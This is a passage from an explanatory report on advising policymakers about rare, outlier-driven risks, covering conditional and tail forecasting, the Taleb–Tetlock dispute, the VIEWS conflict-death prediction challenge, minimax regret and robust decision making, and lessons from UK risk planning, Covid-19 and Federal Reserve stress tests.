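An adviser can ask forecasters about an outlier actor's decision separately from the population's response to it. In May 2024, someone advising on the New York toll might have asked whether traffic entering the zone would fall by at least 10 percent that July. A single probability would have combined drivers' behaviour with the governor's decision on the toll. It would have been better to ask separately whether the toll would start on time and whether traffic would fall by that much if it did.

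Suppose forecasters give a 90 percent chance that the toll will be in force and an 80 percent chance that traffic will fall by the specified amount if it is. If traffic would almost certainly not fall that far without a toll, the probability that it will is 0.9 × 0.8, or about 72 percent. A traffic model can inform only the 80 percent estimate. The 90 percent estimate depends on Governor Hochul and others with power over the toll, so an adviser can update it when the political pressure changes without changing the traffic forecast.

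The question about traffic is conditional, meaning it is about what will happen if something else happens first. Policy advice needs many such forecasts, and the evidence that AI is good at them is weaker. Alexander reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. They are working on a new test.

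Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes. If a governor is more likely to cancel a toll when the economy is weak, a forecast of traffic after a cancellation will partly reflect the weak economy. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Advisers can't rerun events in New York this way, so they should ask forecasters which other conditions they assumed.

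Advisers should also ask forecasters for their reasons. De Neufville argues that a bare probability is hard to act on, because a decision-maker needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. For the governor's decision, a forecaster could name developments that would double the estimated chance of a cancellation, such as a poor poll in the suburbs or a private warning from party leaders. The adviser can then watch for those and return to the forecaster when one occurs.

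## Forecasting how large an event will be

A single probability is most of what an adviser needs to know about whether a governor will cancel a toll, but wars, epidemics and attacks also vary enormously in size. A forecast of a 2 percent chance that a conflict will kill more than 1,000 people next year doesn't distinguish between 1,100 deaths and a million. An adviser deciding how much to spend on prevention needs a forecast of the size as well.

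### Probability and expected loss

The 2 percent is an exceedance probability, the probability that a quantity will pass a stated threshold. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme events, argues that researchers often confuse it with the expected loss, the average of all possible losses weighted by their probabilities.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, use an identity that shows the difference. If X is the number of deaths and K is the threshold, the expected loss from events above K is

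K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx

where the integral runs from K upwards. The first term counts the first K deaths of every event that passes the threshold. The integral adds the deaths beyond K one at a time, each multiplied by the probability that the event gets that far.

If an event's death toll X has a Pareto tail with tail index α above 1, the expected number of deaths from events that kill more than K people is K × P(X > K) × α/(α − 1). The lower the index, the more the largest events dominate this total. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of an event that kills more than 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 60 if α is 1.5 and 220 if α is 1.1, although the yes-or-no forecast is 2 percent in both cases. A government willing to spend £2 million to prevent one death should therefore pay up to £120 million to rule out such an event if α is 1.5, and up to £440 million if α is 1.1.

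Multiplying the threshold by the probability of passing it gives an estimated loss of 20 deaths at either index. Taleb (2020) shows in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that this estimate is close to the true expected loss when the quantity follows a normal distribution and the threshold is very high, because most events that pass the threshold do so only narrowly. Under a power law with index α, the true expected loss is α/(α − 1) times the estimate, however high the threshold. It is 3 times the estimate at an index of 1.5 and 11 times at 1.1.

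Probability and expected loss can move in opposite directions. For example, a type of attack might kill 100 people on average, with death tolls that follow a Pareto distribution. If the distribution's index falls from 1.5 to 1.1 and the average stays the same, the chance that an attack kills more than 200 people drops from 6.8 to 3.3 percent, because most attacks are now smaller. But the expected loss from attacks above 200 deaths rises from 41 to 73 deaths per attack, because the few large ones are much larger. A forecaster who correctly reported the lower probability would make large attacks look like a smaller problem, even though the expected deaths from them had risen.

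At a tail index of 1 or less, such as Cirillo and Taleb's 0.67 for war deaths, the formula gives an infinite expected loss. The true figure is finite because deaths can't exceed the world population, but any estimate of it depends heavily on the assumed maximum. With the same 2 percent chance of passing 1,000 deaths, the expected loss is about 11,500 deaths if the tail continues up to 8 billion and about 5,700 if it stops at 1 billion. A forecast of the chance of passing 1,000 deaths can't show which limit is right.

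### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Taleb and Philip Tetlock, whose project identified the superforecasters, distinguished "binaries", which have a yes-or-no outcome, from "vanilla" exposures, where the gain or loss varies in size. They argued that real risks are mostly vanilla, and that using binary bets to protect against them can be disastrous. Taleb later compared a yes-or-no forecast of "disaster" to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

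In 2022 Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo applied the argument to pandemics in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*. In their summary, governments should handle pandemics by studying the whole distribution, especially the shape of its tail, rather than by relying on champion forecasters. The tool for this is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models the largest cases. In the article, they also called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that tried to assess tail risks through sports-like tournaments.

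Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied the same year, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, that assessing tail risks had never been the goal. The US intelligence agencies wanted their analysts to make better probability judgements, which required questions that would resolve soon enough to show who was accurate.

They proposed a division of labour based on signal detection theory, which compares correct alarms with false ones. In their illustration, based on rough figures from the tournaments, superforecasters who catch 84 percent of real events also raise the alarm in 50 percent of the cases where nothing happens. Ordinary forecasters who catch as many events raise it in 67 percent of those cases. Forecasters reduce false alarms by improving their forecasts, and policymakers decide how many to accept. Someone as worried about catastrophe as Taleb would accept many.

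Tetlock and colleagues' best argument is that extreme caution also rests on probabilities. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had conceded that some warnings of catastrophe are frivolous. But anyone who dismisses a warning as frivolous has judged it improbable, even without giving a number. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology. Tetlock and colleagues give the examples of genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Governments also can't afford to prepare for every imaginable disaster, so they have to rank them.

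Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and they do not know at what point the methods stop helping. For tail risks, they recommend asking forecasters for full probability distributions and using stricter scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score.

Taleb and colleagues responded in 2023 with the identity above, and also showed that a small error in probability can correspond to an enormous error in size. Suppose forecasters try to name the death toll that a war has a 0.2 percent chance of exceeding, but name one that it has a 2 percent chance of exceeding. The probability is off by only 1.8 percentage points, but the death toll is too low by a factor of 4.6 if the index is 1.5, and by a factor of 77 if it is 0.53, Clauset's estimate for wars between states. Taleb and colleagues concluded that skill at forecasting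 the probability "provides no information" about the expected loss. They also asked what practical difference it would make to revise the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent.

By then the two sides disagreed about what the 2013 paper meant. Tetlock cited it as recognising that the two approaches complement each other, while Taleb read it as saying the exact opposite. They also attacked each other's records in ways that do not help settle the argument. Tetlock's side asked for the results of Taleb's investment strategies, and Taleb's side asked why superforecasters were not rich.

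Taleb is right that one exceedance probability, however accurate, does not determine the expected loss. But it is an overstatement to say that the probability provides "no information". For a given tail index, the expected loss is proportional to the probability, so a rise from 1 to 10 percent multiplies the expected loss by ten. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in autumn 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic had risen that much. Taleb's doubt is reasonable for a change from 15 to 17 percent, which raises the expected loss by only 13 percent.

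Extreme value theory has its own weakness, because its forecasts depend on an estimate of the index. If the estimate is 1.1 with an error of 0.1, the expected loss in the 1,000-death example could be anything from 120 deaths to infinity.

Tetlock and colleagues establish that setting priorities among catastrophes requires judging their probabilities, but not that superforecasters judge them well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not settle that question.

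An adviser can use skilled forecasters to estimate the chance that an event such as an invasion or outbreak will begin, because tournaments test them on similar questions. Past cases are probably a better guide to how large the event could then become.

### A contest for whole distributions

Researchers who study armed conflict have tried to forecast the whole distribution of possible death tolls. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS, an early-warning system that publishes forecasts of conflict deaths. The British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), though users rarely tell the researchers how they use them.

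In an earlier VIEWS contest, described in *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022), researchers forecast how violence in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. PRIO found that combining all the models gave a significantly better forecast than the average model. But *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change.

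Entrants in that contest forecast a single number for each place and month, which can hide the main danger. Suppose Country A has a 60 percent chance of 2 deaths next month and otherwise none, while Country B has a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths and otherwise none. The mean is 1.2 deaths in both. An aid agency with one field hospital on standby should prepare it for Country B, because two deaths do not require a field hospital. But the agency could not choose between the countries by comparing their means, and if it used the most likely outcome instead, it would choose Country A, where that outcome is 2 deaths, compared with none in Country B.

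The 2023/24 challenge therefore asked for distributions. Thirteen teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths in conflicts involving a state from July 2024 to June 2025, and submitted 24 sets of forecasts. For each place and month, a team could submit up to 1,000 possible death tolls. For Country B, 10 of the 1,000 tolls would be 120 deaths and the other 990 would be 0. Some teams forecast deaths for whole countries, and others for squares about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East.

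Most of the outcomes were zero. In the historical data, 87 percent of country-months had no deaths, while a few had thousands. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) gives figures for August 2024 to July 2025, almost the same 12 months as the contest. Ukraine had 57,166 conflict deaths, more than three times the next highest total, 17,427 in Israel and Palestine. These figures probably include some violence that the contest left out, such as fighting between criminal groups in Mexico.

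### How the contest scored a distribution

The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and let y be the number of people who actually die. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each x, the squared difference is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question, namely whether there will be x deaths or fewer. The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible threshold, and lower is better. If a forecast is a single number, its CRPS is the distance between that number and the actual one.

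Hegre and colleagues consider a forecast with a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 101. If nobody dies, F is 0.9 between 0 and 101 when it should be 1, so the score is 0.1² × 101 = 1.01. If 101 people die, F should be 0 over that range, so the score is 0.9² × 101 = 81.81.

The CRPS takes size into account, but as with the Brier score, a rare catastrophe has little effect on the comparison between forecasters. If Country B really has a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths, a forecaster who reports that chance has an expected score of 1.188. A forecaster who always predicts no deaths has an expected score of 1.200, only 1 percent worse. Even in a month when 120 people die, the first forecaster scores 117.6 and the second scores 120.

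One of the organisers' two secondary measures is a logarithmic score based on ranges of deaths, such as 101 to 250. On this measure, the forecaster who ignores the risk in Country B does 22 percent worse on average than the one who reports it. But every toll above 1,000 falls into the same range, so a forecast of 2,000 deaths gets the same score as one of 200,000.

The other measure scores only the range that should contain the outcome 90 percent of the time. For Country B, that range is zero to zero whether or not the forecaster reports the 1 percent risk. Hegre and colleagues chose 90 percent because even 1,000 numbers are too few to locate the more extreme points of such distributions reliably. Therefore, none of the three measures tests the far tail well.

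### A simple benchmark in the lead

In February 2025, PRIO reported that Conflictology, a benchmark the organisers had added on the scoring committee's advice, was ahead of every team for both countries and smaller areas.

Conflictology takes a country's monthly death tolls from the latest 12 months of data and treats them as equally likely outcomes for every month of the forecast. If nine of those months had no deaths and the other three had 5, 20 and 200, it gives a 75 percent chance of no deaths and a 1 in 12 chance of each of the other three tolls. One version for smaller areas also includes the tolls from neighbouring grid squares.

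Conflictology works well because wars often continue at roughly their recent level and peaceful countries usually stay peaceful. But it assigns zero probability to a death toll above the past year's highest, and to war in a country that has been at peace for the past year.

A 2024 preprint by Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) shows the consequences in earlier years. The table gives the average CRPS for whole countries.

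| Year | Always predict no deaths | Repeat the last known month | Conflictology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 20 | 14 |
| 2019 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 2020 | 32 | 24 | 21 |
| 2021 | 87 | 86 | 77 |
| 2022 | 121 | 131 | 124 |
| 2023 | 54 | 679 | 50 |

Conflictology was the best of these three methods in every year except 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. That year it did slightly worse than predicting no deaths anywhere. Repeating the last known month failed badly in 2023, presumably because October 2022 had been exceptionally violent somewhere and the method predicted the same deaths for every month of 2023.

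More complex models can do better. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) lists the teams' scores for 2018 to 2023. Six models beat Conflictology's average of 49.4, and the best, which looked for past sequences of violence with a similar shape, scored 44.9. Three others scored between 1.6 million and 44 million, probably because their forecasts included a few absurdly large death tolls, so a forecaster can also make the tail far too heavy. The teams already knew what had happened in those years when they submitted their final models, so the live results are more informative.

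The contest ended in 2025, and PRIO publishes the results on an online leaderboard. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) report in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that their models ranked first among all contributions for the smaller areas in the evaluation of the live forecasts. Conflictology was a benchmark, not a contribution, so this ranking does not show that their models beat it. It is also unclear whether any team beat it for whole countries.

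Mittermaier and colleagues first estimate the chance that anyone will die in a square, then the distribution of deaths if someone does. In the test years, their best models scored on average 0.007 points better than the best benchmark. The gap is small partly because nearly all squares are peaceful and add almost nothing to the average. In their simulations, getting the forecast wrong for another 10 percent of the violent squares added 0.018 to 0.027 points, so the models' lead is equivalent to correcting the forecast for roughly 3 or 4 percent of those squares.

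A few extreme cases still determine the size of the scores. Across the six test years, the correlation between the main model's average CRPS and the total number of deaths was 0.99998. The model was better at predicting where people would die than when.

Mittermaier and colleagues ranked the main model against five benchmarks country by country, and it came fifth on the CRPS. The model always assigns a small probability to violence, which slightly worsens its score where none occurs, and about half the countries had none. In countries with violence, it ranked first, but that comparison leaves out false alarms in peaceful countries, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

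Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent randomness of conflict may come from missing data, for example on the motives of key actors. An adviser worried about an outlier actor would most want to add information about those motives. Canada's defence department has since started a similar contest with ten teams, due to finish in 2026.

### How to ask for a tail forecast and check it

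An adviser should begin by naming a quantity, a place and a deadline, such as deaths in fighting between two named countries by 31 December. "War" is too vague, because a war can kill 200 people or a million.

If one person's decision could change the scale of the event, the adviser should ask for a separate distribution for each choice. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a leader orders an invasion, which would kill about 50,000 people, and that otherwise border clashes will kill about 100. The mean is about 1,100 deaths, which is not close to either outcome. A method based on the past year's clashes would not account for a possible invasion.

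The next step is to ask for quantiles, which are the death tolls that match stated probabilities. The adviser can ask which toll the conflict would pass in only 1 case in 50, and which in only 1 case in 500. If the answers are x₁ and x₂, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the tail follows a power law between them, the implied tail index is

α = ln(p₁/p₂) / ln(x₂/x₁)

Two forecasters might both answer 1,000 deaths to the 1-in-50 question, but 4,600 and 8,100 to the 1-in-500 question. Their implied tail indices would be 1.5 and 1.1, and their expected losses from events above 1,000 deaths would be 60 and 220 deaths. Few people could say with confidence which 1-in-500 answer is better, so the adviser should not rely on quantiles alone.

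Asking about several thresholds provides a cross-check. The table shows what each forecaster should say if the power law continues.

| Threshold | Chance of passing it, α = 1.5 | Chance of passing it, α = 1.1 | Expected loss above it, α = 1.5 | Expected loss above it, α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 2% | 2% | 60 | 220 |
| 10,000 deaths | 0.06% | 0.16% | 19 | 175 |
| 100,000 deaths | 0.002% | 0.013% | 6 | 139 |

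At an index of 1.1, events above 100,000 deaths account for 63 percent of the expected loss, although the chance of one is only about 1 in 8,000. Forecasters have no practice with probabilities this small. They may find it easier to estimate how likely a conflict that has passed 1,000 deaths is to pass 10,000. That probability should be about 3 percent at an index of 1.5, 8 percent at 1.1 and 21 percent at 0.67. The adviser can compare their estimate with the share of past conflicts above 1,000 deaths that went on to pass 10,000.

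Forecasters should also state the tail index they are assuming, its error and the cases used to estimate it. With an index of 1.5 and an error of 0.2, the expected loss in the example is between 49 and 87 deaths. With an index of 1.1 and the same error, the expected loss has no upper limit unless forecasters assume a maximum event size. A single expected loss is then misleading. The adviser should instead use the chance that an event will exceed each threshold, and state any maximum the forecasters have assumed.

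Once outcomes are known, the adviser can check how often they exceeded the stated levels. Out of 100 independent forecasts, about ten outcomes should exceed the 1-in-10 level and about one should exceed the 1-in-100 level. The 1-in-100 level is hard to test because, even if the true rate of exceeding it is 3 percent, there is a 19 percent chance that no more than one of the 100 outcomes will do so.

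The adviser should also check the forecast sizes, by fitting a tail index to the events that passed the threshold and comparing it with the forecaster's. A forecaster can be right about how often conflicts pass 1,000 deaths and still be wrong about how large those conflicts become. Checking either frequency or size requires many separate conflicts, because twelve monthly forecasts of the same war are closer to one case than to twelve.

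## Choosing a policy that holds up if an outlier acts

Even with a good forecast of an event's probability and size, policymakers still have to choose how to respond. The policy that works best on average may fail badly if one person acts, while a policy that can withstand that person's actions works less well whenever nobody acts.

Suppose a health ministry needs a two-year supply of a drug that few companies make. Under policy A, it buys from one company for £10 million. If the company's owner stops deliveries, the shortage costs another £500 million. Under policy B, the ministry spends £20 million because it also keeps a second supplier ready. A stoppage would then cost another £100 million. The owner is the outlier actor, and nobody knows how likely a stoppage is.

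### Expected loss and the switching point

If p is the probability that the owner stops deliveries, the expected losses in £ million are

A: 10 + 500p

B: 20 + 100p

A and B do equally well on average when 400p = 10, or p = 2.5 percent. A is better on average when p is lower, and B is better when it is higher.

An adviser can report the switching point without knowing p. The ministry then only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 1 in 40 (2.5 percent). Forecasters whose estimates run from 4 to 15 percent disagree widely, but B is better at every value in that range.

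If the estimates run from 1 to 6 percent, the adviser can compare the two possible mistakes. At 6 percent, A's expected loss is £40 million and B's is £26 million, so choosing A costs £14 million more. At 1 percent, the expected losses are £15 million and £21 million, so choosing B costs £6 million more. B is the safer choice because it risks the smaller mistake.

The £500 million is an average over short and long stoppages, so it should come from a forecast of the whole tail. If the true average were £1,000 million, the switching point would fall to 1.1 percent.

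### Minimax regret

Some decision-makers do not trust any estimate of p. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) sets out rules they can use without probabilities. One is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose greatest possible regret is smallest. A policy's regret is its loss minus the loss of the policy that would have been best in the circumstances that occurred.

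| Policy | Loss if the owner keeps supplying | Loss if the owner stops | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 510 | 390 |
| B | 20 | 120 | 10 |

B costs £10 million more than A if the owner keeps supplying, but A loses £390 million more than B if the owner stops. B is therefore the minimax-regret choice.

Minimax regret differs from avoiding the largest loss, which Manski calls maximin. Suppose B cost £200 million and a stoppage added £300 million. B's worst loss would be £500 million, slightly less than A's £510 million, so maximin would still favour B. But B's greatest regret would be £190 million and A's only £10 million, so minimax regret would favour A.

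With two policies and two outcomes, minimax regret always picks the policy with the lower expected loss at p = 50 percent. That is very cautious if the real chance is 1 percent, because A is then better on average.

Manski also considers splitting the population between two policies, which limits the damage if either one turns out to be a mistake. If the ministry could apply B to 97.5 percent of its purchases and A to the rest, the greatest regret would fall from £10 million to £9.75 million. That reduction hardly justifies running two policies, but if each policy had a greatest regret of £100 million, an even split would halve it. The calculation assumes that losses shrink in proportion to each policy's share, which may not hold if the owner can choose where to cause a shortage.

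### Robust decision making

Real choices have many more than two outcomes. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a RAND method for finding policies that do tolerably across many futures instead of starting from one best estimate.

The ministry and its advisers first agree on their goals, the possible policies, the uncertainties, and a model that links a policy to its results. Here the uncertainties might be the probability of a stoppage, from 0 to 10 percent, and the damage that a second supplier would prevent, from £50 million to £800 million. A computer then simulates both policies in thousands of futures, each with its own combination of these values. If it samples both ranges evenly, B is cheaper in about 66 percent of the futures.

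Next, analysts search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails. In this example, B is better whenever the probability times the prevented damage exceeds B's extra cost of £10 million. Analysts need an algorithm to find such conditions in models with dozens of uncertainties. They show the ministry the trade-offs, design a new policy to fix the failures, and run the cycle again.

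The 66 percent reflects the range of p the analysts chose, not the probability that B will be cheaper. If they had let p run only up to 2 percent, B would have been cheaper in just 9 percent of the futures. The condition for preferring B is the same in both cases, so it is more useful to report than the percentage.

RAND researchers used an early version of the method to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. Their simulation had 30 uncertain inputs and 1,611 futures. All the futures reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A tax alone did best if new technology spread easily and climate damage was small. Otherwise a tax combined with subsidies did best, and the combination's regret was fairly small even in the futures where a tax alone was better. The researchers then had an algorithm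 search for futures that would overturn this result, and it found none.

Researchers can also use minimax regret to make the final choice. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) took 100 climate policies, each the best for one of 100 possible worlds. It calculated every policy's regret in every world and picked the policy whose maximum regret was smallest.

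Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that relying on predictions can be counterproductive for problems like climate change. The ministry still needs some view of whether p is above 2.5 percent, but robust decision making postpones that judgement until people know which probability matters.

### When someone invents a catastrophe

The main objection to minimax regret is that the result depends on which scenarios are listed. Suppose an opponent of B adds a scenario in which the second supplier delivers contaminated doses, adding £1,000 million to B's losses and nothing to A's. B's greatest regret rises to £1,010 million, compared with £390 million for A, so the rule now favours A. A supporter of B can then add a stoppage bad enough to reverse the result, so the choice depends on who imagines the largest disaster.

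Manski answers that the list is subjective but has to be credible, based on data and plausible theory. If regulators test every batch, the ministry can probably drop the contamination story from the list. Advisers can also agree on the list before calculating which policy it favours. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) notes that the usual theory likewise defines the set of possible states beforehand. But any plausibility limit may exclude a possibility that is merely unfamiliar, and Manski acknowledges that decision theory does not cover possibilities nobody has thought of.

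Switching points help with scenarios that remain on the list, as long as the imagined losses are moderate. If p is 5 percent, B's expected loss is £10 million lower than A's, so a £1,000 million contamination would change the choice only if its probability is above 1 percent. A drug regulator could judge whether a probability that high is credible. But if the opponent raises the imagined loss to £1 trillion, the switching point falls to 1 in 100,000, and nobody has a track record of judging such small probabilities.

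The cost of false alarms is another reason not to prepare for everything. If the ministry buys 100 such drugs and each has a 1 percent chance of a stoppage, choosing B for all of them costs an extra £1,000 million and prevents expected losses of only £400 million. This argument is strong when the ministry faces many similar risks and can survive a few losses, but weaker when a single loss would be irreversible, because savings elsewhere cannot make up for it.

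### Reasonable worst cases in Britain

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst-case scenario as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, each scored from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact.

The scores help rank risks but are too coarse for some choices. The middle likelihood band runs from 1 to 5 percent, and the ministry's switching point of 2.5 percent lies inside it. An official who knew only that the likelihood of a stoppage was in that band could not tell whether A or B was better.

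COVID-19 exposed a more serious problem with how officials chose scenarios. Internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) required each scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and to rest on suitable background information. According to the inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the 2019 assessment had one scenario with 820,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and another with only 200 from a newly emerging disease. Officials had based the second scenario on the 2002 to 2003 outbreak of SARS, which spread much less easily than COVID-19. The inquiry concluded that another coronavirus outbreak at pandemic scale had been foreseeable and that leaving it out was a fundamental error.

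Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that the secretariat lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. That is a fair reason not to plan for an unlimited number, but adding one scenario between 200 deaths and 820,000 would have taken little work compared with what followed.

The inquiry also found that planners gave too little attention to prevention in their scenarios. The influenza scenario left out the effect of any countermeasures, and planners concentrated on coping with mass illness instead of stopping it. They also hadn't assessed the harm countermeasures might do. British economic output fell 25 percent between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. A comparison of policies therefore has to include the losses each response causes.

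The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios, and the 2026 register includes a pandemic from an unknown pathogen. The inquiry also wants likelihood to have less weight. A low estimated likelihood should not keep a scenario off the list, but likelihood still has to affect spending, or the government would pay for a second supplier for everything.

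### Stress tests of banks

The US Federal Reserve tests large banks against a hypothetical recession each year. Its models combine the scenario with data from the banks to project their losses (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bank with larger projected losses must normally hold more capital.

The 2026 scenario had unemployment at 10 percent and house prices down by 30 percent, according to Barchart (2026). Banks with large trading businesses also had to assume that their largest counterparty, or trading partner, defaulted. This tests banks against an outlier actor without requiring an estimate of how likely the default is.

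The Federal Reserve reported that banks in its stress test absorbed more than $708 billion in hypothetical losses while their capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test as higher rate assumptions* (2026) attributes this good result to the scenario's interest rates, not to safer loans. Fortune (2025) reported that the previous year's test was milder than the one before it and left out banks' exposure to private credit, a $2 trillion market that worried some Federal Reserve researchers. Passing means that a bank survived the scenario tested, and a better result may only mean that the scenario changed.

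The Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test results did not affect how much capital banks had to hold, because the Fed was reviewing its models. A stress test provides information, but it offers protection only if it changes reserves or behaviour.

### Searching for scenarios with AI

Software could ease the shortage of staff that Hammond described. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a planning program rather than a language model. An analyst writes down which events are possible, what each requires and what it changes. The program then finds every distinct outcome that a short chain of these events can produce. It does not rank outcomes by likelihood, so it gives familiar ones no priority.

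The program started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. It found eight outcomes, which included wars between five of the 15 pairs of countries. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and all three were among those it found. The researchers presumably knew about those wars when they wrote the rules, so this does not show that the program could have found them in 2021. In a test on shipping, it found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the production stops of January 2024.

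Abdelwahed and colleagues write that scenarios from language models read smoothly but often contradict themselves. Soleimani (2025), in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, found that the models also do not set a scenario's severity independently of the prompt. GPT-5.6-luna and Llama-3.1-8B produced 2,420 usable recession scenarios for seven large economies, from prompts that each suggested a range for the recession's depth. GPT-5.6-luna's average recession depths fell within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of the range, although the prompt had told it not to default to the middle. Without the suggested ranges, its recessions were 1.6 percentage points milder.

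The simulated losses also had too thin a tail. In the historical data, the average loss beyond a high threshold was 1.86 times the threshold, compared with about 1.15 times in the main simulation. The thin tail came from the normal distribution in Soleimani's risk model, not from the language models. Soleimani recommends using language models to write a scenario's story and identify the industries it would affect, and having people set its severity.

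*Simulation Agent* (2025) describes a similar division of labour, in which a language model turns a plain-language question into a simulation run and explains the result. The health ministry could ask a language model for fifty ways deliveries might stop, then use past shortages and a simulation to estimate the damage. The inserted-agent test could show which of the fifty change the choice of policy.

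### Reducing leverage, holding reserves or watching for signs

Policy B reduces the owner's leverage, because the owner no longer controls the only supply. The ministry could instead build a stockpile. Suppose this policy, C, costs £35 million in total and a stoppage then adds only £40 million.

It could also start with policy A and watch for a warning sign, such as the owner selling a factory. Suppose monitoring costs £1 million and hiring the second supplier at short notice costs £15 million. The sign appears before 80 percent of stoppages, early enough to act, but also appears in 10 percent of cases where the owner keeps supplying. The table gives losses in £ million, with averages for the warning-sign plan.

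| Response | Loss if the owner keeps supplying | Loss if the owner stops | Cheapest on average when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A alone | 10 | 510 | Below 0.8% |
| Policy A with a warning sign | 12.5 | 203 | 0.8% to 8.3% |
| Policy B, second supplier | 20 | 120 | 8.3% to 25% |
| Policy C, stockpile | 35 | 75 | Above 25% |

The warning-sign plan now has the lowest average loss when the chance of a stoppage is around 2.5 percent, the old switching point. Minimax regret instead favours the stockpile. With the stockpile on the list, the best possible loss after a stoppage is 75, so B's greatest regret rises from 10 to 45, while the stockpile's is 25. However, the stockpile has the lowest average loss only if a stoppage is more than 25 percent likely. Adding a policy can therefore change the recommendation, just as adding a scenario can.

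Warning signs help only if somebody acts on them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* calls February 2020 "a lost month", even though it found that all four UK governments knew that up to 80 percent of the population could catch COVID-19 in the reasonable worst case. A useful plan names the warning sign, the action it triggers and the person who must take it.

Reserves are the most useful response to an outlier nobody has listed. The drug stockpile would also help if a factory burned down or both suppliers stopped at once. The UK government maintains stockpiles and response teams for the same reason, to deal with consequences that many risks share. But reserves can run out, and some expire.

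Reducing an outlier's leverage can prevent the harm altogether, but it may also slow useful decisions. If New York law had required a legislative vote to halt the congestion toll, Governor Hochul could not have stopped it alone in June 2024. She also could not have acted alone if the toll had turned out to be harmful.

### When the outlier reads the advice

These calculations assume that the ministry's policy doesn't affect the owner's behaviour. But under A, the owner could demand almost £500 million to resume deliveries, whereas under B the ministry would not pay much more than £100 million. B therefore makes a threat less attractive, so using the same p for both policies understates B's advantage.

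Publishing a warning sign can make it useless. If the owner learns that the ministry is watching for factory sales, the owner can stop deliveries without selling anything first. In the example, if the sign appears before fewer than about 26 percent of stoppages, the warning-sign plan is not the cheapest at any value of p.

An attacker can also change targets. Suppose an attack would cost £500 million at a city's main station and £400 million at a smaller one, and barriers would cut the loss at the main station to £100 million. The barriers save £400 million if the attacker always chooses the main station, but only £100 million if the attacker reads about them and goes to the smaller one. Planning for the worst case makes more sense against such an attacker than against the weather, because the attacker may look for the worst case.

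The UK government assesses malicious risks over two years instead of five because they can change more quickly, and it keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the public register. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, proposed in 2025 to make its stress test more transparent. Banks could use the added information to prepare for a recession, or to move into assets that do well in the test but are just as risky outside it. Even without such intent, a bank's positions at the time of the test can affect its results. According to S&P Global (2026), the Federal Reserve said that trading positions reflecting "atypical client behavior" in late 2024 had helped the 2025 results.

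An adviser can usually publish measures that work even when the outlier knows about them, such as a second supplier or a stockpile, and keep the exact warning signs confidential. The adviser should then arrange for an independent reviewer to see the confidential part. Between 2008 and 2019, British risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, never received one, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

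## Telling decision-makers what the model leaves out

An adviser who has settled on a policy often has only a page, or a few minutes, to explain it to a minister or a mayor. The forecast takes up one line, but the adviser also has to convey how much the result varies within the model, how much to doubt the model, and which actors left out of the model could change the outcome.

### What a confidence interval covers

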